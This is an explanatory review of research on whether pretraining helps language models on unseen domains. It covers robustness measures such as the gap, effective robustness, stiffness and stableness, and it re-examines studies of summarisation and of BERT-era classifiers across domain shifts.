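# Does broad pretraining on unlabelled text help language models in unseen domains, or fit the training domains more tightly?

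## What the question means and how transfer is measured

Developers usually build a language model for a particular task in two stages. They first pretrain a neural network on a very large body of unlabelled text by having it predict missing or upcoming words. They then fine-tune the same network on labelled examples of the task. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that much of the research on this subject uses, was pretrained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, often a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples.

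Those labelled examples tend to come from a few sources, because labelling takes time and money, but users then apply the model to text from other sources. Pretraining covers far more varied language than fine-tuning does, so it may help the model on this new text, or it may do little more than improve the model on the kind of text that the labelled examples came from.

### From book reviews to kitchen goods

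Suppose a developer wants a program to sort product reviews into positive and negative but has labels only for book reviews. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) studies this situation using Amazon reviews. In its examples, a happy reader calls a book "packed with fascinating info" and an unhappy one finds the plot "very predictable", while buyers of kitchen products describe them as "a breeze to clean up" or "leaking on my countertop".

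A simple text classifier computes a weighted sum over words and phrases. Training on book reviews sets the weights of phrases that occur in book reviews. "A breeze" never occurs there (it lies outside the support of the training data), so it contributes zero to every training example, and no number of labelled book reviews can determine its weight. Unlabelled kitchen reviews can help because "a breeze" appears in them alongside "excellent", "good" and "highly recommended", which people also write about books they like. Blitzer and his co-authors built an algorithm that links such phrases, so the weights learned for the familiar ones carry over to the new one without any labelled kitchen reviews.

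Pretraining offers the same opportunity on a much larger scale, which is the basic reason to expect it to transfer. But Blitzer and his co-authors knew their target domain and collected text from it. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, call that unsupervised domain adaptation, and treat generalisation to targets unknown in advance as a harder problem. Broad pretraining falls between the two, because its developers did not have kitchen goods in mind but their corpus may well contain kitchen reviews.

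In this example, books are the source domain, which supplies the labelled training data. Kitchen goods are an unseen domain because the training data include no labelled kitchen reviews, even if the pretraining corpus contains unlabelled ones. A test on book reviews held out from training is in-distribution, and a test on kitchen reviews is out-of-distribution.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, so two domains can differ in their text, in the labels that the same text deserves, or in both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test generalisation, gives an example of the same text needing different labels: "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Everyday usage is looser. Ramponi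 and Plank observe that "domain" can refer to topic, style, genre or register, and usually means whatever corpus is at hand. Researchers have almost always treated the Penn Treebank's Wall Street Journal text as news, for example, though it also contains reviews and some prose. The apparent size of a domain shift therefore depends partly on how the experimenter defined the domains.

### Two ways to fit the training data

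The complaint that a pretrained model merely fits its training distribution can refer to the labelled source data or to the pretraining corpus. In the first case, a powerful classifier trained on book reviews might learn that certain authors' names go with high ratings, which helps with other book reviews but not with reviews of kitchen products. In the second case, the classifier works on kitchen reviews, but only because the pretraining corpus contained plenty of similar text, and it would fail in a domain that the corpus lacked.

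Published experiments mostly address the first meaning. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* covers 619 experiments from 449 papers and classifies each by where the data shift occurs, such as between pretraining and fine-tuning or between fine-tuning and testing. Most examine the shift from training or fine-tuning data to test data. Far fewer examine how the pretraining corpus relates to the test data. According to the review, this is because pretraining corpora are enormous and often not public, which makes the relation very hard to analyse.

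The competing hypotheses make different predictions about the review classifier:

- **Broad transfer.** The pretrained classifier should beat one trained from scratch (that is, on the labelled book reviews alone) on kitchen reviews, and by more than its better score on books would lead one to expect. It should keep some of that advantage in domains that its corpus lacked.
- **Tighter fit to the source.** The score on books should rise while the score on kitchen goods falls, stalls, or rises less than it normally does in classifiers that good on books.
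- **Coverage by the pretraining corpus.** The results on kitchen goods should look like broad transfer if the corpus held such reviews. The advantage should disappear in domains without similar text, so an experiment can separate this hypothesis from broad transfer only with some knowledge of the corpus.

Pretraining might also simply produce a better classifier, raising both scores as more labelled book reviews would. It would then help in unseen domains without giving the model any special ability to transfer. To distinguish this from broad transfer, we need to estimate how much improvement on kitchen goods to expect in that case.

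### The out-of-distribution score and the gap

The most direct measure is the out-of-distribution score itself, which is what a kitchen retailer cares about. But this score reflects both general competence and robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second does better on the shifted test, but its score drops by 14 points between the tests while the first model's drops by only 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

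That loss is the gap, the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on it heavily when they compare pretrained models with older ones. (Summarisation researchers have a related pair of measures, stiffness and stableness, which concern the level of a system's scores across datasets and how well they hold up from one to another.)

The gap compares scores on two different tests, one of which may be harder, so it can even be negative. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on transcribed telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on telephone text and 82.3% on letters, a genre absent from the labelled data. This is probably because the letters were a little easier, not because BERT had learned letters better than telephone calls.

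Calderon and colleagues make the point with a thought experiment. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of B and C, a gap of 15 both times. Now suppose that a model trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores only 70 on C. Against these reference points the model from A is 5 points short on B, and on C it is 5 points better than a model trained there. Calderon and colleagues call the usual gap the source drop and the shortfall against a model trained on the target domain the target drop. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

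source drop = target drop + (in-domain score on the source − in-domain score on the target)

The bracket measures relative difficulty, not how well the model transfers. Calderon and colleagues found that differences in difficulty accounted for at least three quarters of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops in five of seven language tasks. Sentiment classification was one of the two exceptions, at about a third. Their sentiment data combined airline reviews with five Amazon categories, including books and appliances. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT pretrained on more text, averaged 95.8 within a domain and 92.8 across domains, but its worst source drop was almost 14 points. Averages like these are safer than single gaps because the differences in difficulty cancel when every domain serves as both source and target.

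Human scores can also help check whether a new test set is harder. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) took more than 100 models built to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested them on new passages, including Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. On the reviews, the models' average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, fell by 17.4 points. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions on each test set, and their own score fell by 3.0 points. Bad questions or obscure passages are therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' loss, though the reviews may still be harder for machines in ways people do not notice.

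### Effective robustness

In the same question-answering experiment, scores on the Amazon reviews rose almost in a straight line with scores on Wikipedia, and the line explained 89% of the variation between models. Its slope was 1.36, so each extra point on Wikipedia came with about 1.36 points on Amazon. The gap between the two scores therefore narrows as models improve, even if no model transfers unusually well. This suggests measuring transfer by how far a model's Amazon score is above or below the line, rather than by the size of the gap.

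In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models and found the pattern across a wide range of image tasks. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of in-distribution training data typically moved a model along the line rather than off it. The fit is closest when both accuracies are probit-transformed, using the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution (Φ⁻¹). The transformation maps 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2, which stretches the scale near the top, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

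Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced, is a model's distance above this line. To study pretraining, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, fit the line to models trained from scratch and see where the pretrained ones fall. For a model f:

effective robustness(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)), where β(x) = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(x) + b)

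Here acc_in and acc_out are the accuracies on the in-distribution and shifted tests, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. The function β predicts the shifted-test accuracy of an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy x.

The table applies this to the review classifier, using invented numbers. The from-scratch models at 80% and 90% determine the line (a is about 0.62 and b about −0.27), and the other two from-scratch models lie on it.

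| Model (invented numbers) | Books | Kitchen | Gap | Kitchen score predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, weak | 60 | 46 | 14 | 46 | 0 |
| From scratch | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| From scratch | 90 | 70 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| From scratch, very strong | 98 | 84 | 14 | 84 | 0 |
| Pretrained P | 80 | 66 | 14 | 60 | 6 |
| Pretrained Q | 90 | 70 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

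Q gets more kitchen reviews right than P, so a retailer should choose Q, even though P has an effective robustness of 6 points and Q has none. P is more interesting to a researcher who wants to know whether pretraining gives more than ordinary accuracy. The gap is also misleading because it is 14 points both for P and for the weakest and strongest models trained from scratch, which have no effective robustness.

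Q's zero also does not show that pretraining was useless. If the same network trained from scratch would have scored 80 and 60, pretraining raised its kitchen score by ten points, as any other method that improved the source score equally would be expected to do. Taori and colleagues call this difference relative robustness, and they want a good intervention to raise both quantities. A pretrained model at 90 and 64 would be harder to judge, because it would beat the 80/60 network on kitchen goods but still fall 6 points below the line, as a tighter fit to the source domain predicts.

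Effective robustness largely accounts for how hard the new domain is, because the line comes from the same two tests. If the kitchen reviews are hard, the from-scratch models also score lower on them, and the line is lower. The measure works only if in-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy closely enough to draw a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that it did not on one medical task, spotting tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, where models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had shifted accuracy ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On tasks where there was a line, image models that they pretrained and then fine-tuned sometimes stayed on it (satellite photographs) and sometimes left it (wildlife cameras), so using this measure does not determine in advance whether pretraining will appear to help.

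Pretraining also blurs what "in-distribution" means. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on two datasets, ImageNet and YFCC. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when YFCC was. A model scores poorly on a reference test that does not match its training data, so the shifted accuracy predicted from that score is low and its actual accuracy looks impressive. Shi and colleagues instead predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once. In a similar comparison between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image dataset, this cut the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one shifted test from 3.9 points to 0.6.

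This problem is less severe for the review classifier, since the pretrained and from-scratch versions both train on the same book reviews. But the pretrained version may also have trained on unlabelled kitchen reviews. Positive effective robustness on kitchen reviews would count against the idea that pretraining only tightens the fit to book reviews, but it wouldn't show whether the model can transfer broadly or had already trained on relevant text.

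## Summarising articles from unseen publishers and datasets

Research on automatic summarisation produced an early and unusually explicit claim that pretraining fits models more tightly to their training data. In *Exploring Domain Shift in Extractive Text Summarization*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers on articles from five news publishers and tested them on articles from those publishers and five others. The summariser that used BERT had the highest average score on both groups, but they concluded that BERT had caused it to overfit, partly because the gap between its two scores was larger than for some alternatives, and partly because it did slightly worse than the alternatives on one further dataset.

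### Ten news publishers

The summarisers are extractive, meaning they copy sentences from an article instead of composing new ones. The model labels each sentence 1 (include) or 0 (leave out). The main score, ROUGE-1, measures the overlap in single words between a summary and one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The articles came from Newsroom, a collection that other researchers had scraped from 38 publications. Wang and colleagues took the ten largest, divided them at random into two groups and called the result MULTI-SUM. Fox News, CNN, Mashable, the New York Times and the Washington Post were the source domains, with about 400,000 training articles in total. The New York Daily News, the Wall Street Journal, USA Today, the Guardian and Time supplied only test articles.

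News publishers seem to differ enough to count as separate domains. A simple classifier picked the right publisher out of the five source domains 75% of the time, against 20% by chance. When a summariser trained on one publisher alone was tested on another, it scored below a summariser trained on the test publisher in all 90 pairings of the ten publishers. The loss was sometimes negligible (0.01 points) but reached 8.63 points for a summariser trained on the Guardian and tested on CNN. One reason is that publishers differ in how much of the story they put in an article's opening. Copying the first few sentences scores 40.3 on Fox News but only 20.8 on the Washington Post.

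### Four ways to train on five publishers

All four of their models share a basic network, in which one component turns each sentence into a vector and another relates the article's sentences to one another. The baseline, called the joint model, trains on the pooled articles of all five source publishers, with no indication of which publisher an article came from.

The BERT model trains on the same pool but also uses sentence features from BERT. Wang and colleagues froze BERT, so training on news summaries changed only the network on top of it. This choice matters for transfer, as a later section discusses.

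The tag model gives each publisher a learned vector, its domain tag, and attaches that vector to every sentence from the publisher. An unseen publisher has no tag of its own, so some training articles are randomly relabelled with an "unknown" tag, which is also used for unseen publishers at test time. Because the relabelled articles can come from any source publisher, the unknown tag's vector has to work for all of them.

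The meta-learning model starts from the tag model and changes the loss, the quantity that training reduces. With the gradient step written out, the loss for a source publisher A is:

loss(A) = γ · L_A(θ) + (1 − γ) · Σ L_B(θ − α∇L_A(θ)), summed over the other source publishers B

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_A(θ) for its error on A's articles. The gradient ∇L_A(θ) is the direction in which that error rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple α of it amounts to an ordinary training step on A. The second term measures the error on publisher B after the step. Suppose A is Fox News and B is CNN. A step that improves Fox News summaries by exploiting a quirk of Fox News will do little for CNN or make it worse, and the second term then stays high. For small steps, a first-order approximation makes this more precise:

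L_B(θ − α∇L_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − α ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The product of the two gradients is positive when a step that helps A also helps B, so training favours parameters for which the same step helps both publishers. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives the tag model. As γ decreased, scores on the source publishers fell while scores on unseen publishers and on the further dataset rose.

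Tags and meta-learning are both supervised multi-domain methods because they use the domain labels of the source data, which BERT does not. Other such methods include domain-adversarial training, which discourages features that reveal the domain, and mixtures of experts, which combine networks specialised in different domains.

The researchers chose CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with human-written highlights, as a more distant test than the unseen Newsroom publishers. The table gives the average ROUGE-1 scores as published.

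| Model | Source publishers | Unseen publishers | Gap | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 34.24 | 32.78 | 1.47 | 40.11 |
| BERT | 35.04 | 33.68 | 1.35 | 39.82 |
| Tags | 34.40 | 33.17 | 1.24 | 40.28 |
| Meta-learning | 33.95 | 33.24 | 0.71 | 40.30 |

### Whether BERT overfitted

Wang and colleagues accept that BERT generalises to some extent within MULTI-SUM, since its gap is smaller than the joint model's. But they rank it below tags and meta-learning, whose gaps are smaller still. They argue that BERT's "vast external knowledge" makes it very good at extracting features, which leads the summariser to overfit MULTI-SUM. The summariser then does well on all ten publishers but fails on CNN/Daily Mail, which differs more. They conclude that pretraining cannot replace supervised methods designed for several domains.

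The scores on unseen publishers fit this account poorly. BERT raised the average score by 0.80 points on the source publishers and by 0.90 on the unseen ones. It improved on the joint model for every unseen publisher, by 0.72 to 1.08 points, and had the best score of the four models on all of them except the New York Daily News. A summariser that had fitted its five source publishers too tightly should have gained less on the others. If BERT did cause overfitting, the model must have overfitted to something that all the Newsroom publishers share.

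Meta-learning had by far the smallest gap between source and unseen publishers, but largely because it did worse on the source publishers. Compared with the tag model it extends, it scored 0.07 points higher on unseen publishers and 0.45 points lower on source publishers. BERT still did better on unseen publishers, which include the Guardian and Time, scoring 0.44 points higher than meta-learning on average.

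The averages also need some care, because they weight each publisher by its number of test articles. The New York Times supplies 39% of the source test articles and is among the harder publishers to summarise. It pulls the source averages down and makes every gap look small. If each publisher counts equally, the gaps are about 3.8 points for the joint model, 3.6 for BERT, 3.6 for tags and 3.1 for meta-learning, so BERT and tags are level. (Some of the gap is just difficulty, since even the best possible choice of sentences scores about 2.5 points lower on the unseen publishers by their weighted averages.)

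Two of the printed averages differ slightly from the publisher scores they summarise. Weighting those scores by test size gives 33.59 for BERT on unseen publishers, not 33.68, and 33.15 for meta-learning, not 33.24. With these corrections, BERT gains about 0.8 points on both seen and unseen publishers, the gap between its two scores is almost the same as the joint model's, and meta-learning no longer beats tags on unseen publishers. BERT then looks like an improvement to the summariser that carried over in full to new publishers. It is harder to say whether the gain is larger or smaller than expected, because four models are too few to fit the baseline used to measure effective robustness.

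BERT scored 0.29 points below the joint model on CNN/Daily Mail. This is a small loss compared with the several points that could be lost by training on the wrong publisher, and with only one score reported per model, we can't tell how much scores vary between training runs. BERT also scored 0.25 points lower on CNN, a publisher it had trained on. These were the only two tests on which BERT did worse than the joint model, and both include CNN articles, so distance from the training data may not be the cause.

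Another problem with this test is that copying the first three sentences of each article scores 40.34 on CNN/Daily Mail, according to the baseline that Wang and colleagues quote in a later table. None of their four models reached that score after training on MULTI-SUM. They had found that the joint model picks the first sentence too often on most publishers, because so many Fox News summaries come from the first sentence. That bias barely lowers its score on a dataset where opening sentences score so well. The differences between the models on CNN/Daily Mail may thus reflect how far each one departs from copying the opening as much as how well it recognises important sentences.

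They also trained the models directly on CNN/Daily Mail, where BERT added 0.93 points to a baseline of 41.33, while tags added 0.13 and meta-learning subtracted 0.07. BERT's features evidently suit these articles, so unless the loss was noise, it must have come from what the network on top learned from Newsroom. This is the paper's best support for their reading. The BERT model may have learned Newsroom's way of summarising more thoroughly than the others and then applied it to articles it did not suit, but the evidence for that is a difference of a third of a point on one dataset.

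### Eleven summarisers across five datasets

A year later, in *CDEvalSumm*, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested transfer between much less similar datasets: CNN/Daily Mail, the BBC articles of XSum, biomedical papers from PubMed, a category of patents, and posts from Reddit. They trained eleven summarisers on each dataset in turn and tested each trained version on all five, which gave 25 scores per summariser. Some of the summarisers were extractive and others were abstractive, meaning that they compose new sentences.

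They defined two measures that reduce the 25 scores to comparable numbers. U_ij is the ROUGE score of a summariser trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j, and N is the number of datasets.

stiffness = (1/N²) Σ U_ij

stableness = (1/N²) Σ (U_ij / U_jj) × 100%

Stiffness is the average of all the scores. Stableness divides each score by the one that the same kind of summariser gets when it trains on the test dataset, then averages the results. It therefore measures how much of that score a summariser keeps when it trains on different data. The paper illustrates both measures with two systems and two datasets, a and b.

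| Training data | System A on a | System A on b | System B on a | System B on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 48 | 40 | 61 | 43 |
| b | 41 | 45 | 46 | 69 |

System A's four scores average 43.5, which rounds to a stiffness of 44. Trained on a and tested on b, it scores 40, which is 89% of the 45 it scores when trained and tested on b. Trained on b and tested on a, it scores 41, which is 85% of the 48 it scores when trained and tested on a. The two same-dataset scores count as 100% by definition, so its stableness, the average of all four percentages, is 94%. System B has a higher stiffness of 55, but its stableness is only 84% because its scores fall from 69 to 43 and from 61 to 46 when it is trained on the other dataset.

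System B scores higher than System A in every cell, including the two where training and test data differ, although Chen and colleagues describe System A as the more robust. System B's stableness is lower because its same-dataset scores, the denominators, exceed System A's by more than its cross-dataset scores do. Stableness therefore has the same weakness as the gap.

Adding BERT to an extractive Transformer had a similar effect. Stiffness rose from 28.02 to 28.98, and stableness fell from 99.05% to 88.93%. Nearly all of the fall came from two test datasets, Reddit and XSum, where the retained share dropped by 33.5 and 16.5 percentage points. BERT had also raised the same-dataset score most on these two, by 5.6 points on Reddit and 6.0 on XSum, compared with less than 2 on each of the others.

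Much of this is arithmetic, because the retained share is divided by the score of the summariser trained on Reddit. That summariser scored only 16.25 on Reddit without BERT and 21.84 with it. If a summariser trained on other data scored 16 on Reddit in both cases, its retained share would be 98% without BERT and 73% with it, although its summaries would be no worse. The original stableness of 99% also looks less impressive, because the summariser had learned so little from the Reddit and XSum training data that training on something else barely lowered its scores.

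Still, BERT lowered some of the cross-dataset ROUGE scores themselves, so the denominator cannot explain these losses. Chen and colleagues give the example of a summariser trained on XSum and tested on CNN/Daily Mail articles.

Stiffness also includes the five same-dataset scores, so it doesn't isolate performance on unseen datasets. The table separates these five scores from the 20 others. Both columns of averages can be calculated from the published stiffness values and same-dataset scores.

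| Summariser | Average on its own dataset | Average on other datasets | Stiffness | Stableness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive Transformer | 29.1 | 27.7 | 28.02 | 99.05 |
| Extractive Transformer with BERT | 32.2 | 28.2 | 28.98 | 88.93 |
| Abstractive LSTM that can copy phrases | 32.2 | 20.5 | 22.81 | 70.71 |
| Abstractive Transformer with BERT encoder | 37.4 | 20.0 | 23.49 | 62.93 |
| BART (abstractive) | 42.9 | 28.9 | 31.66 | 73.83 |

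BERT improved the extractive Transformer's score by about 3 points when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but by less than half a point when they did not. In MULTI-SUM the two gains were equal. A likely reason is that the unseen publishers in MULTI-SUM were closer to the training data. Learning more about how Fox News and CNN summarise their stories should help a model summarise Wall Street Journal articles, but knowing more about BBC summaries may not help it at all with a patent. This result is the closest either study comes to showing that pretraining fits a model more tightly to the source domain, though the average score on other datasets still rose slightly.

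Abstractive summarisers lose much more when the data change, since they have to imitate the style of the summaries as well as find the content. An older abstractive model in the table, built on LSTMs (a type of network that preceded the Transformer), has no BERT encoder but can copy phrases from the article. It did as well on unfamiliar datasets as the abstractive Transformer with a BERT encoder, which was 5 points better on familiar ones. The two models differ in more than pretraining, and Chen and colleagues found that a BERT encoder greatly improved the stiffness of an otherwise similar Transformer. But copying evidently protects a summariser against unfamiliar data, and a pretrained encoder alone does not replace it.

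BART did far better than the BERT version, scoring 5.4 points higher on its own dataset and 8.9 points higher on the others. BART's encoder, which processes the article, and its decoder, which writes the summary, were pretrained together. In the BERT version only the encoder was pretrained, so the decoder had to learn to write from the labelled summaries alone. BART's stableness was also higher, despite the larger denominators, and was the best of any abstractive summariser in the study, though still well below the extractive ones. BART was pretrained on more text than BERT, so we cannot credit the whole difference to the decoder. The comparison still shows that more thorough pretraining can help more on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pretraining caused overfitting.

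Chen and colleagues also checked factual accuracy, using a classifier that predicts whether each summary sentence is consistent with the article. On the datasets they had been trained to summarise, BART and an abstractive Transformer without pretraining scored about the same, with 53% and 54% of sentences classified as consistent. On other datasets the Transformer scored 52% and BART scored 64%. The classifier is crude, and marked some sentences as inconsistent even though extractive summarisers had copied them word for word. It also tends to give higher scores to summaries that copy a lot, which may partly explain BART's advantage on other datasets. Even so, the result is in the same direction as the ROUGE scores.

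### Results with larger models

Later studies of transfer in summarisation compare pretrained models with one another, or compare several ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model. Unlike the two older studies, they therefore cannot measure what pretraining contributes. They do show how later models behave when the domain changes, as well as some problems with ROUGE.

Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *DomainSum*, distinguish three sizes of domain shift. The largest is a change of genre, for example from news to text-message conversations. A change of style is a move between news publishers, as in MULTI-SUM, and a change of topic is a move within one publisher, for example from soccer to crime stories. They fine-tuned BART and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model many times larger, on one domain at each level and tested both on the others. Changes of genre hurt performance most and changes of topic least.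 BART usually scored higher, but Llama's scores varied less across styles and topics, which Yuan and Zhang take as a sign that it generalises better.

Their other results suggest that Llama's scores held steady in new domains because it had gained little from fine-tuning. On a combined ROUGE score, BART reached 42.0 on CNN articles after fine-tuning on them, while Llama reached 20.6. Llama had already scored 17.5 on the same articles with no examples, and on soccer stories fine-tuning lowered its score from 25.1 to 23.1. A model that gains little from fine-tuning has little to lose in a new domain, as with the extractive Transformer that retained 99% of a poor score.

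A summary in the wrong style also scores lower on ROUGE, even when its content is right. In *Can one size fit all?*, DeLucia and Dredze (2025) moved multi-document summarisers between news, scientific papers and Reddit conversations. Summarisers of about BART's size kept the style of their training data. One trained on news pulled quotations out of a Reddit discussion, and one trained on science inserted citations. When news-trained models moved to the other two domains, their ROUGE-1 score fell by 51% on average, while an automatic rating of relevance rose by 2%.

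Llama 3.1 8B received no fine-tuning, only a single example summary from the source domain. It outscored the smaller models on factual consistency and general quality, but not on similarity to the reference summaries. The quality ratings come from another trained model, which has its own biases. That model gave the human-written science summaries a consistency score of 0.55, compared with 0.78 for the machine-written ones. I would therefore not rely on the exact margins, but the stylistic carry-over is plain from the summaries themselves.

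Fine-tuning a large model on the wrong domain can also make its summaries worse. In *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes (2025) used 14 datasets of scientific, medical, legal and news text to train adapters for Llama 3 8B. Adapters are small add-on modules that leave the original model unchanged. The researchers tested the adapters on four new collections, most of which they chose because the articles appeared after Llama 3's release. Human judges trained in each field compared summaries from the unmodified model with summaries from a model whose adapters came from other domains. They preferred the adapted model's summaries in only 2% of scientific, 18% of medical, 16% of news and 10% of legal cases.

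The best ROUGE scores came from same-domain adapters in all four fields, for example 0.275 on scientific papers against 0.197 for adapters from other domains. But those best scores came from single adapters, while all the cross-domain results that Afzal and colleagues report came from combinations of two or three, and combining adapters tends to lower the score whatever their domain. Among combinations only, the cross-domain ones scored higher in three of the four fields, so the harm from using the wrong domain is less clear than the first comparison suggests.

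The most recent of these experiments shows the same tension between scores and gaps as the 2019 study. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on CNN/Daily Mail. Instead of ROUGE, they used a win rate, the percentage of cases in which another language model chose the output over the human-written summary.

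| Training of Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit data | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| Example summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| Example summaries, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| Example summaries, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

Training on example Reddit summaries raised the win rate on news by 20 points, more than it did on Reddit. DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse summaries, then added 22 points on news and 30 on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as over-specialising to the source domain because of the large gap between its Reddit and news win rates. They recommend GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate model scores the summaries the model generates during training. But DPO and GRPO ended up less than a point apart on news. Nearly all of the difference between their gaps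 comes from DPO's much higher win rate on Reddit, so the gap alone is not evidence that DPO made the model worse at summarising news.

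## Pretrained and older models compared on seven language datasets

The main early evidence that pretraining helps on unseen domains came from a broader comparison than the summarisation studies. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT and its relatives with older kinds of language model. The pretrained models' performance usually dropped less when the data changed, but their advantage ranged from enormous to almost nothing, and they differed from the older models in more than pretraining.

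### Thirteen models and seven datasets

The simplest of the older models used a bag of words, which ignores word order. Others used word2vec or GloVe to represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. They combined these vectors by averaging them, with an LSTM, or with a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. The pretrained Transformers were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a more compact version of BERT) and DistilBERT (a small network trained to imitate BERT).

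Four of the seven datasets concern sentiment: short film reviews by critics (SST-2), long film reviews by the public (IMDb), Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews. In the other three, models judge how similar two sentences are in meaning (STS-B), answer questions about CNN and Daily Mail articles (ReCoRD), or judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Hendrycks and colleagues created a shift between training and test data by splitting a dataset, for example by cuisine or product category, or by pairing two similar datasets. They trained models on one part or dataset and tested them on another without any adaptation.

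Only five of the seven datasets have results for older models. The MNLI results cover only Transformers, and the Amazon results cover only BERT Base. BERT's steady MNLI scores on telephone conversations and letters therefore show that a pretrained model can transfer, but not that it transfers better than an older one.

### Large advantages on some shifts and none on others

Each cell in the table gives the score on the source domain and then on the unseen one. The first two rows are correlations with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

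| Shift | LSTM (word2vec) | Convolutional (word2vec) | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions to video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines to MSR paraphrase set | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Long film reviews to short ones | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
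| Short film reviews to long ones | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| American to Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 89.6 → 88.6 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The models differed most strikingly on captions. The LSTM lost half its score when it moved from image captions to video captions, while RoBERTa lost nothing. An LSTM trained on video captions scored 85.9, so the drop wasn't because they are too hard for an LSTM.

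Pretraining did much less to prevent a drop in score on the MSR paraphrase set, which contains sentence pairs from news articles. After training on headlines, which are also news, BERT Large scored 24.7 points lower on this set than on headlines. About 7 of those points are due to the paraphrase set being harder, since BERT Large scored only 81.6 even when it trained on that set. The other 18 are due to training on headlines instead. The LSTM did far worse, and its ratings were unrelated to the human ones.

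On restaurant reviews, almost every model did about as well on a new cuisine as on the one it was trained on. The convolutional network with word2vec never lost more than 2.6 points between any two of the four cuisines, and no pretrained model lost more than 2.8. On Amazon reviews, BERT Base predicted star ratings about as well when it was trained on one of men's, women's or baby clothing and tested on another, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

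### Accuracy, size and amount of text

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that higher accuracy alone does not explain pretrained models' smaller gaps, because higher accuracy does not reliably bring a smaller gap. The long film reviews provide a good check because both convolutional networks scored 91.0 on them, almost matching BERT Base's 91.8. On short reviews, the convolutional networks fell to 83.0 and 80.0, while BERT Base scored 87.6. Its lead of about 5 to 8 points is far larger than the 0.8-point difference on the long reviews, the source data, would suggest. This is close to a finding of positive effective robustness, though there are too few older models to fit a reliable line.

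Model size explains little of the difference in gaps. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps than their smaller versions, and on the MSR paraphrase set BERT Large scored 6 points below BERT Base. Size did improve accuracy on ReCoRD, where BERT Large scored about 13 percentage points higher than BERT Base, whichever newspaper the questions came from.

The amount of pretraining text is a more plausible factor. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of BERT's corpus as 13 gigabytes and RoBERTa's as 160. RoBERTa did better than BERT Large on nearly every unseen domain. But quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because models built on GloVe vectors transferred much worse than BERT, even though the vectors came from roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT was trained on 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues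 suggest that the diversity of the text and the training task, predicting parts of the text from the rest, may also matter.

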